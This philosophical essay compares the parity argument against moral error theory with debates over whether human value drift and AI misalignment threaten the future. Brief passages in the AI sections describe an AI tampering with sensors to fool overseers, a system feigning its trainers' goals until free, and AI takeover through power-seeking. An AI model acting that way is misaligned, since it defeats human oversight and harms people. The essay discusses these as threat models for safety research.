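Terence Cuneo developed the argument at length in *The Normative Web* (2007), and Cosker-Rowland gave it a shorter form six years later:

1. According to moral error theory, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no reasons for belief.
3. There are reasons for belief.
4. So there are categorical reasons, and moral error theory is false.

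In this argument, a reason for belief is a consideration, such as evidence, that bears on whether something is true. The comfort a belief would bring does not count. Premise 2 is the *parity premise*, which in its general form is the claim that any objection to the first case applies equally to its companion. Premise 3 is the *existence premise*, the claim that the companion facts exist. Christopher Cowie has argued that the two premises cannot work together, but several defenders of the argument disagree.

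The case for parity rests on examples. Dinosaur bones give everybody a reason to believe that dinosaurs once lived, including people who would rather not believe it. Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, adds that life expectancy statistics give you reason to believe that you will die before your 120th birthday, however much you want to live longer. These reasons seem as categorical as the reason to save the child. So if a demand without a demander is strange when it concerns action, it should be just as strange when it concerns belief.

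Cuneo defends the existence premise by posing a dilemma to anyone who denies it. If there is a reason to believe that there are no reasons for belief, the view defeats itself. If there is no such reason, then there is no reason to believe anything else either, and nobody's beliefs are ever justified or irrational. Cuneo adds that there could then be no arguments for anything, because a premise supports a conclusion by giving us a reason to believe it. He doubts that Mackie, who believed in the power of argument, would have had much sympathy with such a view.

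Cosker-Rowland argues for the same premise by appealing to knowledge. If someone knows something, she has some justification for believing it, and if she has some justification, she has a reason to believe it. So one example of knowledge is enough. A person who is thinking knows that there is thought, and she can't be wrong about this because believing it involves thinking.

Philosophers had earlier argued against error theory, in the manner of G. E. Moore, that we are more certain that torturing children for fun is wrong than we are of any premise for the theory. Jonas Olson answered that evolution would have made us certain of this whether or not it was true. The choice of example matters because he could not give the same answer about the belief that there is thought.

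The doubtful step is from justification to a categorical reason. An error theorist could agree that people know things but take "justified" to describe only how a belief came about, for example by a process that usually produces true beliefs. Cosker-Rowland objects that error theorists refuse to reinterpret moral concepts to fit the world, so they should not reinterpret the concept of knowledge either. This demand for consistency is fair, but it assumes that the ordinary concept of knowledge involves categorical reasons as much as the ordinary concept of moral duty does, which is what people who deny parity dispute.

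### Error theorists who doubt reasons for belief too

Bart Streumer accepts the parity premise and its consequences. He defends an error theory about all normative judgements, so he holds that nobody has ever had a reason to believe anything. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023), a critical survey of the error theorists' replies, points out that on this view a person in pain has no reason to believe that she is in pain, and could not have had one.

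This theory implies that there is no reason to believe it, but not that it is false, so strictly speaking it does not refute itself. Cuneo calls such a theory toothless. Its defender can reply that he was trying to find out what is true, and that a valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion even if nobody has a reason to accept it.

Moore's kind of objection is harder to answer. Most of us are more confident that a person looking at her hands has reason to believe she has hands than we are of any premise in Streumer's argument. Streumer replies that we cannot believe the theory at all. Anyone who understood it would see that it implies there is no reason to believe it, and he thinks a person can't believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it. So we would find the theory incredible even if it were true, which means that our disbelief is no evidence against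 it.

*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* tests this with a student whose professor convinces him that he has no reason for anything he believes. Presumably he would go on believing most of it anyway. Streumer admits that he is partly stipulating what counts as a belief, but critics of his theory mean belief in the ordinary sense, and such a student seems possible in that sense. Even if Streumer is right about belief, this helps his theory only to a limited extent. If we would reject the theory whether or not it was true, our rejecting it is not evidence for or against it, so all the support for the theory has to come from his other arguments.

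Olson's initial position, in his 2014 book on error theory, was that there are no irreducible reasons for belief, but there are reasons that depend on a person's aims or on the norms of a role or activity. A historian has this kind of reason to follow the documents, much as a chess player has reason to move her bishop diagonally. An error theorist can have the same kind of reason to believe his own theory, so Cuneo's dilemma is much less of a problem for him.

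The 2023 survey objects that reasons cut down in this way are no longer reasons. Suppose you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, which gives you a reason to read the textbook tonight, but you watch television instead. If your reason consists only of your wish to pass and the fact that reading would help, then you either wanted to pass less than you wanted to watch, or didn't notice that reading would help. Neither is a failure of rationality, so nobody could criticize you for being irrational. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to keep the idea of irrationality, but an error theorist who has already given up wrongness may be prepared to give up irrationality too.

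### Denying that morality and belief are alike

Olson later changed his mind, and in *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) he argues that we can plausibly reject the parity premise. People who reject it look for a relevant difference between moral reasons and reasons for belief. They usually argue that we can explain reasons for belief in ordinary terms, as facts about evidence, but can't do the same for moral reasons.

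Chris Heathwood makes the case with Moore's open question argument. Someone can say without contradiction that a thing fits a non-moral description of goodness, such as "what we desire to desire", but is not good. This holds for any such description, so none gives the meaning of "good". Heathwood then applies the same test to belief. "This fact makes the claim more probable, but it is no reason to believe it" strikes him as incoherent in a way that even "suffering is intrinsically good" does not. If that is right, claims about reasons for belief may just be claims about probability, which involves nothing strange.

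Cosker-Rowland replies with counterexamples. Being in your office today makes it more probable that you will die there today, but if you are in good health, it seems to be no reason to believe that you will. The second counterexample applies even if a reason has to make the claim highly probable. If a man has been taking his wife's birth control pills for a year, it is highly probable that he is not pregnant, but his taking the pills is no reason to believe it.

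The two examples do not rule out every analysis of this kind. In the office example, the probability of a death there rises but stays low, and in the pills example, a high probability doesn't change. Neither is a counterexample to an analysis that requires a reason to both raise the probability and leave it high. But Cosker-Rowland's wider point still holds. People who disagree about how evidence is related to probability don't seem to be contradicting themselves, so no such analysis looks true simply because of what the words mean.

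Hilary Kornblith instead bases reasons for belief on desires. He argues that whatever we want, we are more likely to get it if we believe what the evidence supports. Cosker-Rowland challenges this view with an example from Cuneo. Ella wants only peace of mind and is so fragile that she has to avoid upsetting thoughts. She comes across excellent evidence that her father has cancer. On Kornblith's view, she has no reason to believe it, since believing it would serve none of her desires. Most of us think she does have a reason, even if she would be better off ignoring it. The example is a good one because it separates what the evidence supports from what is useful to believe.

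In 2018 Olson proposed that reasons for belief come from the function of belief, which is to help people navigate and explain the world by carrying largely correct information. A belief that ignores the evidence does this job badly, just as a blunt knife cuts badly, and nobody needs strange facts to explain what is wrong with a blunt knife. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* considers this more promising than his earlier view but points out that morality may have a function too. David Copp, a moral realist, holds that moral norms help people with the problems of living together. If a function is enough to make reasons for belief real and unmysterious, Copp can say that it does the same for moral reasons. There would then be moral facts, and error theory would be false.

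So a reduction that rescues error theory has to succeed for belief and fail for morality. Cowie attempts one in his book *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*. According to a review, he tries to reduce reasons for belief to descriptive facts and rejects the idea that evidence is itself a normative notion. This seems the most hopeful of the error theorists' replies, because evidence appears to be more closely tied to facts about what indicates what than moral duty is to any descriptive fact. Nobody has yet produced an analysis that all sides accept, but few philosophical concepts have one.

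The 2023 survey concludes that the parity argument stands. Khuramy and Schulz (2025), in *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, defend a way of rejecting it against recent objections. They conclude that these objections will do little to persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical normativity, and that the parity argument therefore loses the force it was supposed to have. They may well be right about whom the argument will persuade, but an undecided person might reasonably find it easier to doubt Mackie's premise that nothing so strange exists than to doubt that evidence gives us reasons.

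### Arguments that the companions do not touch

Richard Joyce objects that the companions argument treats error theory as if it rested only on the premise about categorical reasons. He thinks the theory is supported by a set of connected arguments, several of which have no counterpart for belief, such as those from moral disagreement, the evolution of moral thinking, and the ties between morality, free will and desert. *Patterns of objectification* suggests that error theorists can also draw on an idea in Mackie's own book, that we read our feelings into the things we have feelings about. Cowie and Rowland reply that an error theorist who relies on free will or desert still has to show that morality essentially involves them. If it doesn't, we could drop that part of our moral thinking and keep the rest.

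Wittwer works out the evolutionary argument in detail. Natural selection can explain why we believe that incest is wrong and that we owe special duties to our families, since these beliefs helped our ancestors survive. This explanation works equally well whether or not the beliefs are true. Perception is different in that our ancestors gained from seeing predators because the predators were there. Wittwer then adds Ockham's razor, the principle that we should deny the existence of things we don't need in order to explain anything. It follows that we should believe there are no moral facts.

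A companions theorist will want to run the same argument against reasons for belief. Perhaps we can also explain by evolution why we trust induction and distrust wishful thinking, without appealing to facts about what we ought to believe. But Wittwer points out that Ockham's razor is a principle about what we ought to believe. Anyone who uses it to argue that there are no such facts has to accept at least one of them, and so ends up believing both that these facts exist and that he should believe they don't. An error theorist about morality avoids this problem because the razor is not a moral principle. Wittwer concludes that the parity premise is false for this argument.

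In this defence, Wittwer grants the existence premise and treats the razor as a genuine reason for belief, one that applies to us whatever we want. An error theorist who uses the argument therefore accepts that there are categorical reasons and can no longer argue, as Mackie does, that they are too strange to exist. He has to argue from evolution instead. Some will also doubt that reasons for belief escape the objection merely because nobody can state it consistently.

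Cosker-Rowland later looked for a version of error theory that would escape the original objection. *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory* limits the theory to *second-personal* reasons, roughly those that come from one person's standing to make demands on another. Reasons for belief are not of this kind, so we could reject second-personal reasons without rejecting reasons for belief. As with narrowing the fragility claim, the narrower theory may leave out some of what it was meant to reject. In 2013 Cosker-Rowland had pointed out that blame goes with wrongness and duty but not with goodness, which error theorists also mean to reject. A theory about demands could likewise fail to cover goodness.

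### Analogy, entailment and absorption

Hallvard Lillehammer distinguishes two kinds of companions argument. An argument *by analogy* relies on the claim that morality and its companion share the supposedly problematic feature. The comparison with disagreement about the age of the earth and the argument from reasons for belief are both of this kind. An argument *by entailment* relies instead on the claim that the companion depends on morality. For example, Cuneo has also argued that to assert or promise something is to take on certain rights and obligations, and that these are moral. If so, there could be no assertions or promises without moral facts. This argument doesn't require assertions to resemble moral facts.

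The objection about our descendants is an argument by analogy. Critics who make it claim that AI systems and future people share two features, values that differ from ours and strong optimization. They do not claim that one outcome depends on the other, so a defender of the AI argument can consistently say that machines could ruin the future even if our descendants would have run it well. The objection is only as strong as the similarity between these machines and our descendants, neither of which exists yet.

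Lillehammer has since added a third kind, *absorption*, in which the arguer claims that morality is part of the companion domain. Russ Shafer-Landau, for instance, argues that ethics is a branch of philosophy and that we should judge it as we judge philosophy in general. Hanson does much the same when he uses "descendants" in a broader sense that includes AI systems. Lillehammer concludes that absorption has the weaknesses of the other two kinds, and Hanson's version seems to support this conclusion. Calling machines our descendants does not make them more like our grandchildren, so anyone who thinks the two differ in some important way can ask the same question again about two kinds of descendant.

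### The replies and their counterparts

| Reply | In the debate over moral facts | In the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the argument under attack | Cuneo and Cosker-Rowland: categorical reasons exist, so Mackie's premise is false | Give up the fragility claim, as Hanson does |
| Accept the unwelcome conclusion | Streumer, and Olson in 2014: there are no irreducible reasons for belief either | Give up the no-catastrophe claim |
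| Find a relevant difference | Heathwood, and Olson in 2018: we can explain reasons for belief in ordinary terms | Reject the drift claim, or narrow the fragility claim so that it spares our descendants |
| Rely on other arguments | Joyce and Wittwer: evolution counts against moral facts only | Argue from other dangers, such as machines killing us |

The analogy is loose, mainly because metaethicists ask whether certain facts exist, while the AI debate is about how a future would turn out. Mackie's premise, as most philosophers read it, is that there are no categorical reasons at all, so a single categorical reason for belief would refute it. But one good future shaped by changed descendants would refute only the strictest form of the fragility claim. A defender could still worry that most such futures would be worthless. People can also influence how the future goes, but they cannot create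 or abolish categorical reasons.

The two debates differ most in the second row. It is very hard to deny that there are reasons for belief, because a person who denies it seems to lose the right to argue for anything, including the denial. A person who expects our descendants to cause a catastrophe may be too gloomy, but he can still defend his view with evidence. In this respect the no-catastrophe claim is closer to Fletcher's companion, the belief that some things are good for us, which most people would hate to give up but could give up without contradicting themselves. Accepting the unwelcome conclusion is therefore easier in the AI case than it is for Streumer.

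Finding a difference also requires another kind of work in the debate over AI risk. Heathwood and his critics can test a proposed analysis by asking whether a sentence sounds contradictory. Showing that future people will differ from machines in the way that matters would require knowing how human values change, what training does to an AI system, and who will hold power.

Joyce and Wittwer offer further grounds for Mackie's conclusion that there are no moral facts. In the last row, however, the other arguments do not support the same conclusion, because the danger that machines will kill us is not by itself a reason to expect a worthless future.

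## First reply: give up the claim that value is fragile

Anyone who expects human values to change greatly, and still thinks our descendants will make a good future, has to give up the fragility claim. The claim is false if strong optimizers whose values differ from ours would usually leave a future that is at least moderately good, so rejecting it does not require thinking that every change of values is an improvement.

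Hanson has held something like this view for years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a research group that studies the future of AI, he did not think AI was likely to destroy much more value than other possible futures would. He is optimistic mainly because he thinks past changes in values have gone well on the whole and AI systems will probably be roughly human in outlook.

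### The record of past change

Hanson thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. About fifty years ago, he says, the public had an unusually vivid picture of a future with nuclear energy, and in effect voted no. Something similar happened more recently with human genetic engineering. If long-term change has been good on balance, that is partly because people didn't know what lay ahead. Our discomfort with a detailed picture of the future is therefore poor evidence that the future would be bad.

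That is a fair warning about gut reactions, but it leaves open by whose standards the change is good. Carlsmith's test was whether the ancient Greeks would approve, on reflection, of our values.

If our ancestors would approve of our values once they fully understood us, the change from their values to ours was not drift, so it cannot show that drift is harmless. If they would still be horrified, as Hanson's story seems to require, then anyone who follows their example and leaves the future alone is accepting successors who would horrify us even on reflection. Carlsmith asks why we should think that is good.

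Hanson could give a better answer. An ancient Greek might dislike much of what we have become without finding it worthless. He might think us impious and too fond of money, but still recognise our friendship, theatre, athletic contests and philosophy, and notice how few of our children die. By his standards, drift would have done some damage but left much of what he cared about. This mixed judgment is enough for the first reply, and it seems more likely than either full approval or complete horror.

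The historical record only partly supports this reply. The fragility claim is about agents who optimize strongly, and nobody in the past had the power to rearrange the world to suit a single set of values. If the Greeks' successors left much of value in place, that may be because none of them could do otherwise. Hanson has since become more worried about cultural drift.

### Machines in human jobs

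Hanson expects that AIs will be "designed and evolved to think and act roughly like humans", because they will have to fit into social roles that people now fill. He also expects laws and social pressure to restrain them, as they restrain us. In his Quillette essay, he adds that the organisations that build AIs and the customers who use them will roughly choose the values that AIs act on. When asked whether he would be content with a universe of paperclips, he generally answers that AI values won't be that alien.

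He suspects that people who find this hard to believe are "othering" the AIs, treating them as enemies because they are different, and he thinks "hate" and "intolerance" are fair words for this. Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously but thinks it doesn't fit the main people it is aimed at. Yudkowsky and those who share his worries don't object to minds made of silicon, and they are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs. Some differences also justify fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to get a lot of power, his neighbours are not bigots for wanting to stop him. So we still have to find out whether AIs would differ from us in a dangerous way.

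On that question, Carlsmith finds Hanson's optimism under-argued. Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. An AI could fit in without sharing our values, just as a spy can be a model employee for years. Hanson also assumes that laws will go on protecting people when AIs hold most of the hard power (the power to coerce), and he tends not to say how alien would be too alien. Carlsmith's impression is that Hanson expects even unrestrained competition to produce a varied and interesting world that keeps some legacies of the present. But a world of many kinds of office supplies might not be much better than a world of paperclips, and the legacies might not be ones we care about.

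These criticisms seem right. A job tests how a system behaves in ordinary circumstances, and even according to the argument from extremal Goodhart, slightly wrong values will do well there. Hanson's point about jobs is also less relevant to the fragility claim than to the target argument's second premise, that AI systems will have values that differ from ours. It helps the first reply only if *roughly* human values are good enough, which depends on how quickly value is lost as a system's values diverge from ours.

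### How much difference is harmless

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that some divergence from human values must be harmless. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a comparable and permanent loss.) She thinks people would probably differ somewhat in their values even after unlimited reflection, so "human values" covers a region and not a single point. Even one person might arrive at different values, depending on accidents of how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within this region, we should expect no worse from it than from a future that other people controlled. A larger region around this one includes values that would lead to harm without the right incentives, but not with them. Society relies on such incentives all the time, since most people who would like to do terrible things find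 that it isn't in their interest. Grace concedes that incentives would probably work for a narrower range of values in very capable AIs.

Grace argues that it isn't enough to show that nobody can align an AI perfectly. The question is how close its values need to be to ours, and nobody knows. Someone might answer that a future under any other human's values would already be a huge loss. Grace replies that anyone who thinks so should worry about problems more general than AI, which is the parity objection again.

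Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some differences do no harm, and they identify a condition under which this is certain. Write U(s) for the true value of an outcome s and V(s) for the AI's estimate of it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let b be the truly best outcome and a the one the AI chooses because it has the highest estimate. Then

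U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the estimates are never off by more than ε, and the middle step holds because the AI preferred a to b. On a scale from 0 for a worthless future to 100 for the best possible one, if no estimate is off by more than 5, the AI's choice is worth at least 90, however hard it optimizes.

This result refutes the unrestricted fragility claim, which says that agents whose values differ from ours at all will ruin the future. But it requires the error to be small for *every* outcome the AI could bring about. Suppose the AI values every outcome correctly except for one worthless outcome, which it values at 101. It will choose that outcome, and the future will be worth nothing, even though the AI's average error across all outcomes may be tiny.

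Jenner and Treutlein expect the second sort of error. Their example is an AI that tampers with every sensor people use to check on the world, so that all seems well when it isn't. A system trained on human approval could judge ordinary situations correctly and still give this one the highest rating, because the people giving approval would have been fooled too. They think differences between humans are more like the harmless sort, since presumably everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it. That seems right about sensors but is less clear in general, since Carlsmith's friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss disagree completely with Yudkowsky about at least one extreme outcome.

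### Faces without noses

Grace also thinks Yudkowsky's examples don't show what people take them to show. A mind without boredom has a whole component of human values set to zero, which tells us little about what happens when every component is present but slightly off. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. Yet programs that learn to generate pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo on a website of such pictures, but she found almost none that were obviously misshapen.

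She suggests that someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan when Yudkowsky published his essay in 2009, and that people kept his conclusion that value is fragile after machines had begun to learn from examples.

Jenner and Treutlein answer that a face generator only has to produce more examples of a kind it has already seen. People want advanced AI to do better than any human has done, and there are no examples of that to copy. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to search for whatever scores highest on a learned measure. When researchers search for the image that a face-recognising program rates as most facelike, the result is not a face. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares made much the same point on Twitter, saying that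 the maximally facelike image doesn't look human yet. Some readers of the exchange objected that successful image generators don't work by maximizing facelikeness, and that future AIs need not maximize a score for goodness either.

Both sides can be right, because Grace's evidence about faces comes from systems that imitate, while the fragility claim is about systems that optimize strongly. The faces are stronger evidence against the narrower claim about agents who lack boredom, sympathy or consciousness, because machines that learn from many human examples seem less likely to miss a whole component of human values than machines that work from a list someone wrote.

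The faces show only that a program can learn what a face is. A program that has learned what people value might still not care about it, and Jenner and Treutlein say that an AI's knowledge of what we want won't help unless developers can make it act on that knowledge. Grace herself mentions a worse case, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers intended until it is free to pursue others. Its real goals could then be almost anything. She thinks that if developers avoid this, the remaining differences could be very small.

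### The argument from population growth

A reader of Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* made the parity objection in the comments, using present-day population rather than distant descendants as the example. The commenter accepted that you can expect to fare badly if every powerful agent is indifferent to you. But people often seem to make the stronger assumption that each additional powerful agent with different values makes your situation worse. If human values differ as much as Carlsmith's essay supposes, that would make ordinary population growth bad for you, since every birth adds such an agent and reduces your share of the world's power. The commenter doubted that you would be better off if the earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The commenter also doubted that 8 billion humans would be better for you than 80 billion agents of human ability, nine-tenths of them AIs,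 assuming the AIs were not warlike, took part in our culture and did not naturally band together against us.

Matthew Barnett defends a similar position in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, arguing that unaligned AIs with legal rights could pursue their goals by getting jobs and exchanging their labour for property. Trade makes both sides richer, so such AIs might well benefit us on balance. He does not assume that they would stay less intelligent than us, and compares them to genetically engineered humans, who would presumably overtake the rest of us eventually. In another discussion, Barnett says that our ancestors made their own trade with less insight into it than we have into ours, and asks whether it was a bad one in hindsight. The Greek problem applies here too, because we are the ones judging in hindsight, rather than our ancestors.

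One reply to the commenter was that most people care about others' welfare for its own sake. Perhaps one person in a hundred doesn't, and those people do a lot of damage. A tenfold increase in population made up entirely of such people would be a disaster. The commenter answered, following Adam Smith, that we get our dinner from the baker's self-interest, and that even a thoroughly selfish person has reason to obey the law and keep a good reputation. This is true while cheating is risky, but self-interest gives us no protection against agents who can take what they want without consequences.

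Another reply was that if the number of agents rises from 8 billion to 80 billion, the average share falls to a tenth, so total wealth has to grow more than tenfold before the average person gains. Economic growth could manage that for a long time. But if somebody eventually puts all the matter within reach to use, growth will end and only the shares will count. The commenter was unmoved, because he expected to die long before then unless progress was rapid. That is a sensible answer about one person's interests, which was all the argument claimed to be about, but the fragility claim is about how good the whole future will be.

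A newborn child joins a world that billions of others already share, and does not control it. Population growth therefore shows that people with different values can be good for one another while power is divided, but not what would happen if one person, or a group with the same values, held all the power. The example gives us a reason to doubt the third premise of both arguments, that the agents will optimize strongly, but it does not weaken the claim that value is fragile.

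### Corporations and governments

In her last objection, Grace restates the whole case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, such as maximizing revenue, and they can do far more than any individual. If value is fragile and nearly every goal gives its owner a reason to seek control, we should expect corporations to take over and leave us with a future about as bad as an empty universe. Most people think corporations cause real problems but don't expect that outcome. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, or are not clever or coherent enough. She says the argument about AI should then mention those features, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

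Jenner and Treutlein do name a difference between corporations and AI systems. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it consists of relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and lose a lot of effort to coordination. AI systems might have none of these limits. The distinction is reasonable, but it saves the argument about AI by appealing to power, and doesn't address how bad a corporation's values would be if it could impose them.

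*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* disputes the choice of corporations as the comparison. If we expect the worst dangers from the most powerful AIs, we should compare them with the most powerful human organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company. The conclusion that such organisations endanger everyone then looks much less absurd, because governments have fought two world wars and hold enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. Even the original comparison is open to an objection from one of Grace's readers, who pointed out that corporations are the ones building advanced AI. A defender could accept that powerful organisations endanger everyone and keep the argument about machines, but would still have to explain why states with conflicting goals have so far coexisted without wiping out the species.

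### What is left of the case for AI risk

Some arguments for AI risk don't use the fragility claim. AI Impacts sets out one in four steps. First, humans will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own. Second, humans won't work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare. Third, the systems will be highly competent and so will gain the power to achieve their goals. Fourth, AIs will therefore control most of the future and direct it in ways that conflict with our long-run welfare or our values.

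The second step requires more than a difference in values, since many different values are compatible with human welfare. The usual support for it is *instrumental convergence*, the idea, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that certain means are useful for a wide range of ends. Energy, materials and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Grace gives the example of one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the agents are still rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects. This argument doesn't require either goal to be repugnant or the winner's world to be worthless.

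*What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence. Bostrom says that obtaining certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, which doesn't imply that the agent will try to seize them. Grace gives an example. She would like some good romance, and control of the universe might help, but getting it would be so difficult and take so many resources that the plan isn't worth considering. Takeover would presumably be easier for an advanced AI, but the argument depends heavily on how much easier, which is an empirical question.

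The number of AIs matters too. A comment on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson pointed out that clever people could in principle combine to overpower everyone else, but never do because they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs may not think of themselves that way either. Conspirators also have to recruit others, and each recruit might report them. Someone replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side, and that if they aren't, the result could look much the same to us whether or not they were united. This is a strong reply, because rival AIs might keep each other in check and still leave humans with nothing to bargain with.

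Hanson grants part of this. He hopes that people overtaken by their successors could retire and live off their investments, but says such hopes are "far from assured" if change speeds up as much as he expects. He adds that anyone who fears AIs much more than future humans must think our descendants far less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them, and he asks how sure they are of that. The commenter who argued from population growth also agreed from the start that we would probably fare badly in a world run entirely by agents indifferent to us. So two of the people who most doubt that different values are ruinous in themselves accept that a great imbalance of power could be dangerous. Despite her objections, Grace still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

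Some other arguments do depend on the fragility claim. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI that obeys its owners may let some people bring about futures closer to what they would choose, and that those futures may be catastrophic by most other people's values. If moderate differences in values aren't ruinous, there must be some further reason to expect a catastrophe, such as an unusually cruel owner. The same list includes the objection that this argument applies to anything that empowers people.

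In a later talk, Carlsmith says that even if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. A civilization with such values might have no place for beauty or consciousness, so one can expect it to be worthless without believing that even small departures from our values would make the future worthless. But human societies also compete, so someone who fears this outcome from machines has to ask whether competition could lead our descendants to it too.

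## Second reply: accept that our descendants' future is at risk too

A person can keep the fragility claim, agree that human values will drift, and conclude that our descendants too are heading for a nearly worthless future. This means giving up the no-catastrophe claim, much as Streumer gave up reasons for belief to keep his error theory. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* took roughly this position, arguing that we should worry about value drift in people as well as AIs, and that AI makes the problem urgent because everything will change faster.

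### The case for steering human values

Carlsmith argues that if our descendants would be no better, by our standards, than paperclip maximizers, we have a reason to steer human values as well as AI. This is hard to dispute, because it doesn't matter much whether machines or our great-grandchildren bring about a worthless outcome.

Hanson has compared such steering to brainwashing. Carlsmith thinks this confuses influencing who will exist with altering someone who already does. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally. But people mostly influence later generations by raising and teaching children who already exist, and a charge of indoctrination can be fair in those cases. Carlsmith says present-day AI training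 also doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, which makes the worry about brainwashing more serious.

Steering our descendants' values also has a drawback by our own standards. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith points out that we value pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards those with different values. A generation that forced its descendants to share its values would give up part of what it wanted to preserve. It might also preserve the wrong values. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) warn that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before it had thought them through. They add that a society too anxious about moral error could become overbearing and stifle the freedom that moral progress needs.

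The philosopher William MacAskill therefore prefers to protect the process by which people choose their values. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes. In such a state, existential risk would plausibly be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. We could aim for this without knowing which values are right. But the approach depends on other people's reflection leading to outcomes we would welcome, and someone who accepts the strongest form of the fragility claim has little reason to expect that.

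### From our descendants to ourselves tomorrow

The reasoning that condemns our descendants may also condemn other people alive today, and Carlsmith applies it to them in *An even deeper atheism*. He quotes Scott Alexander, who says that moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but disagree about extreme ones. Taken far enough, Alexander says, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Many people also care mainly about themselves and their families. Two complete egoists each want good things for themselves, so neither would want a universe arranged to suit the other.

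People who share most of a moral theory can disagree just as badly. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith notes that the two groups think alike and even read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty one.

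Classical utilitarians might then split among themselves. In an example Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman, they reflect and reach slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, so one group wants to fill the universe with "hedonium-1" and another with "hedonium-2". (Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.) Yudkowsky has said that if you began to mutate an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly. If so, a universe of hedonium-2 could be nearly worthless to people who wanted hedonium-1.

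Finally, the argument applies even to your own future self. Your values may change a little when you read a book, fall in love or have indigestion, and you would not endorse every such change on reflection. By tomorrow you may be another agent whose values differ slightly from those you hold today. To be safe, you would have to become dictator of the universe immediately, and Carlsmith jokes that you would always be too late.

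Carlsmith explores this view but does not hold it, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans, given control of everything, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He complains, and repeats in *Being nicer than Clippy*, that the ideas behind the AI argument have a "momentum" towards distrusting more and more agents.

One of those ideas is that nothing corrects moral reflection when it goes wrong. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects its goals. An AI that starts with a jumble of motives and tries to make them consistent could therefore end up wanting almost anything. Humans start with a jumble too. They resemble one another more than they resemble AIs, but Carlsmith asks how much resemblance is enough to avoid the same result, which the argument doesn't settle.

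### Where the regress could stop

Someone who fears for the distant future but trusts himself tomorrow needs a reason to think the danger begins somewhere in between. The obvious reason is that values change only a little in a day, and perhaps the changes become ruinous only after building up for centuries. This position is consistent, and it explains why nobody fears next week. But extremal Goodhart gives no threshold at which change becomes ruinous, so a defender would need some other reason to place one between next week and the next millennium, and to think that both our descendants and AI systems will cross it.

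He might instead exempt changes that people would endorse on reflection. On this view, your values haven't drifted if a good argument changes your mind. That may exempt changes caused by the book, but not those caused by indigestion. It also doesn't help with the two kinds of hedonium, since both groups have already reflected. To stop the regress here, he would have to show that people who reflect end up with similar values, which is one form of the third reply.

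The regress could also stop because people share power. If the two groups of utilitarians each controlled half of the universe, each would get about half of what it wanted rather than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think that partial agreement about values, combined with trade, is a more plausible route to a very good future than full agreement. They also warn that threats and extortion could wipe out the gains. Carlsmith traces much of the problem to imagining a single agent in complete control. Sharing power is the best of the three stopping points, but anyone who relies on it denies that our descendants will meet the conditions of the fragility claim, and so no longer needs to accept that their future will be worthless.

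The unrestricted version of the second reply therefore has no principled limit. It also assumes that people now alive share a set of values that can be called "ours". If they would hold different values on reflection, and small differences are ruinous, there is no shared standard by which to judge the future. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026), which Łukasz Stafiniak wrote with the AI model Claude, concludes that the fragility claim would then be incoherent, because there would be no single target to miss.

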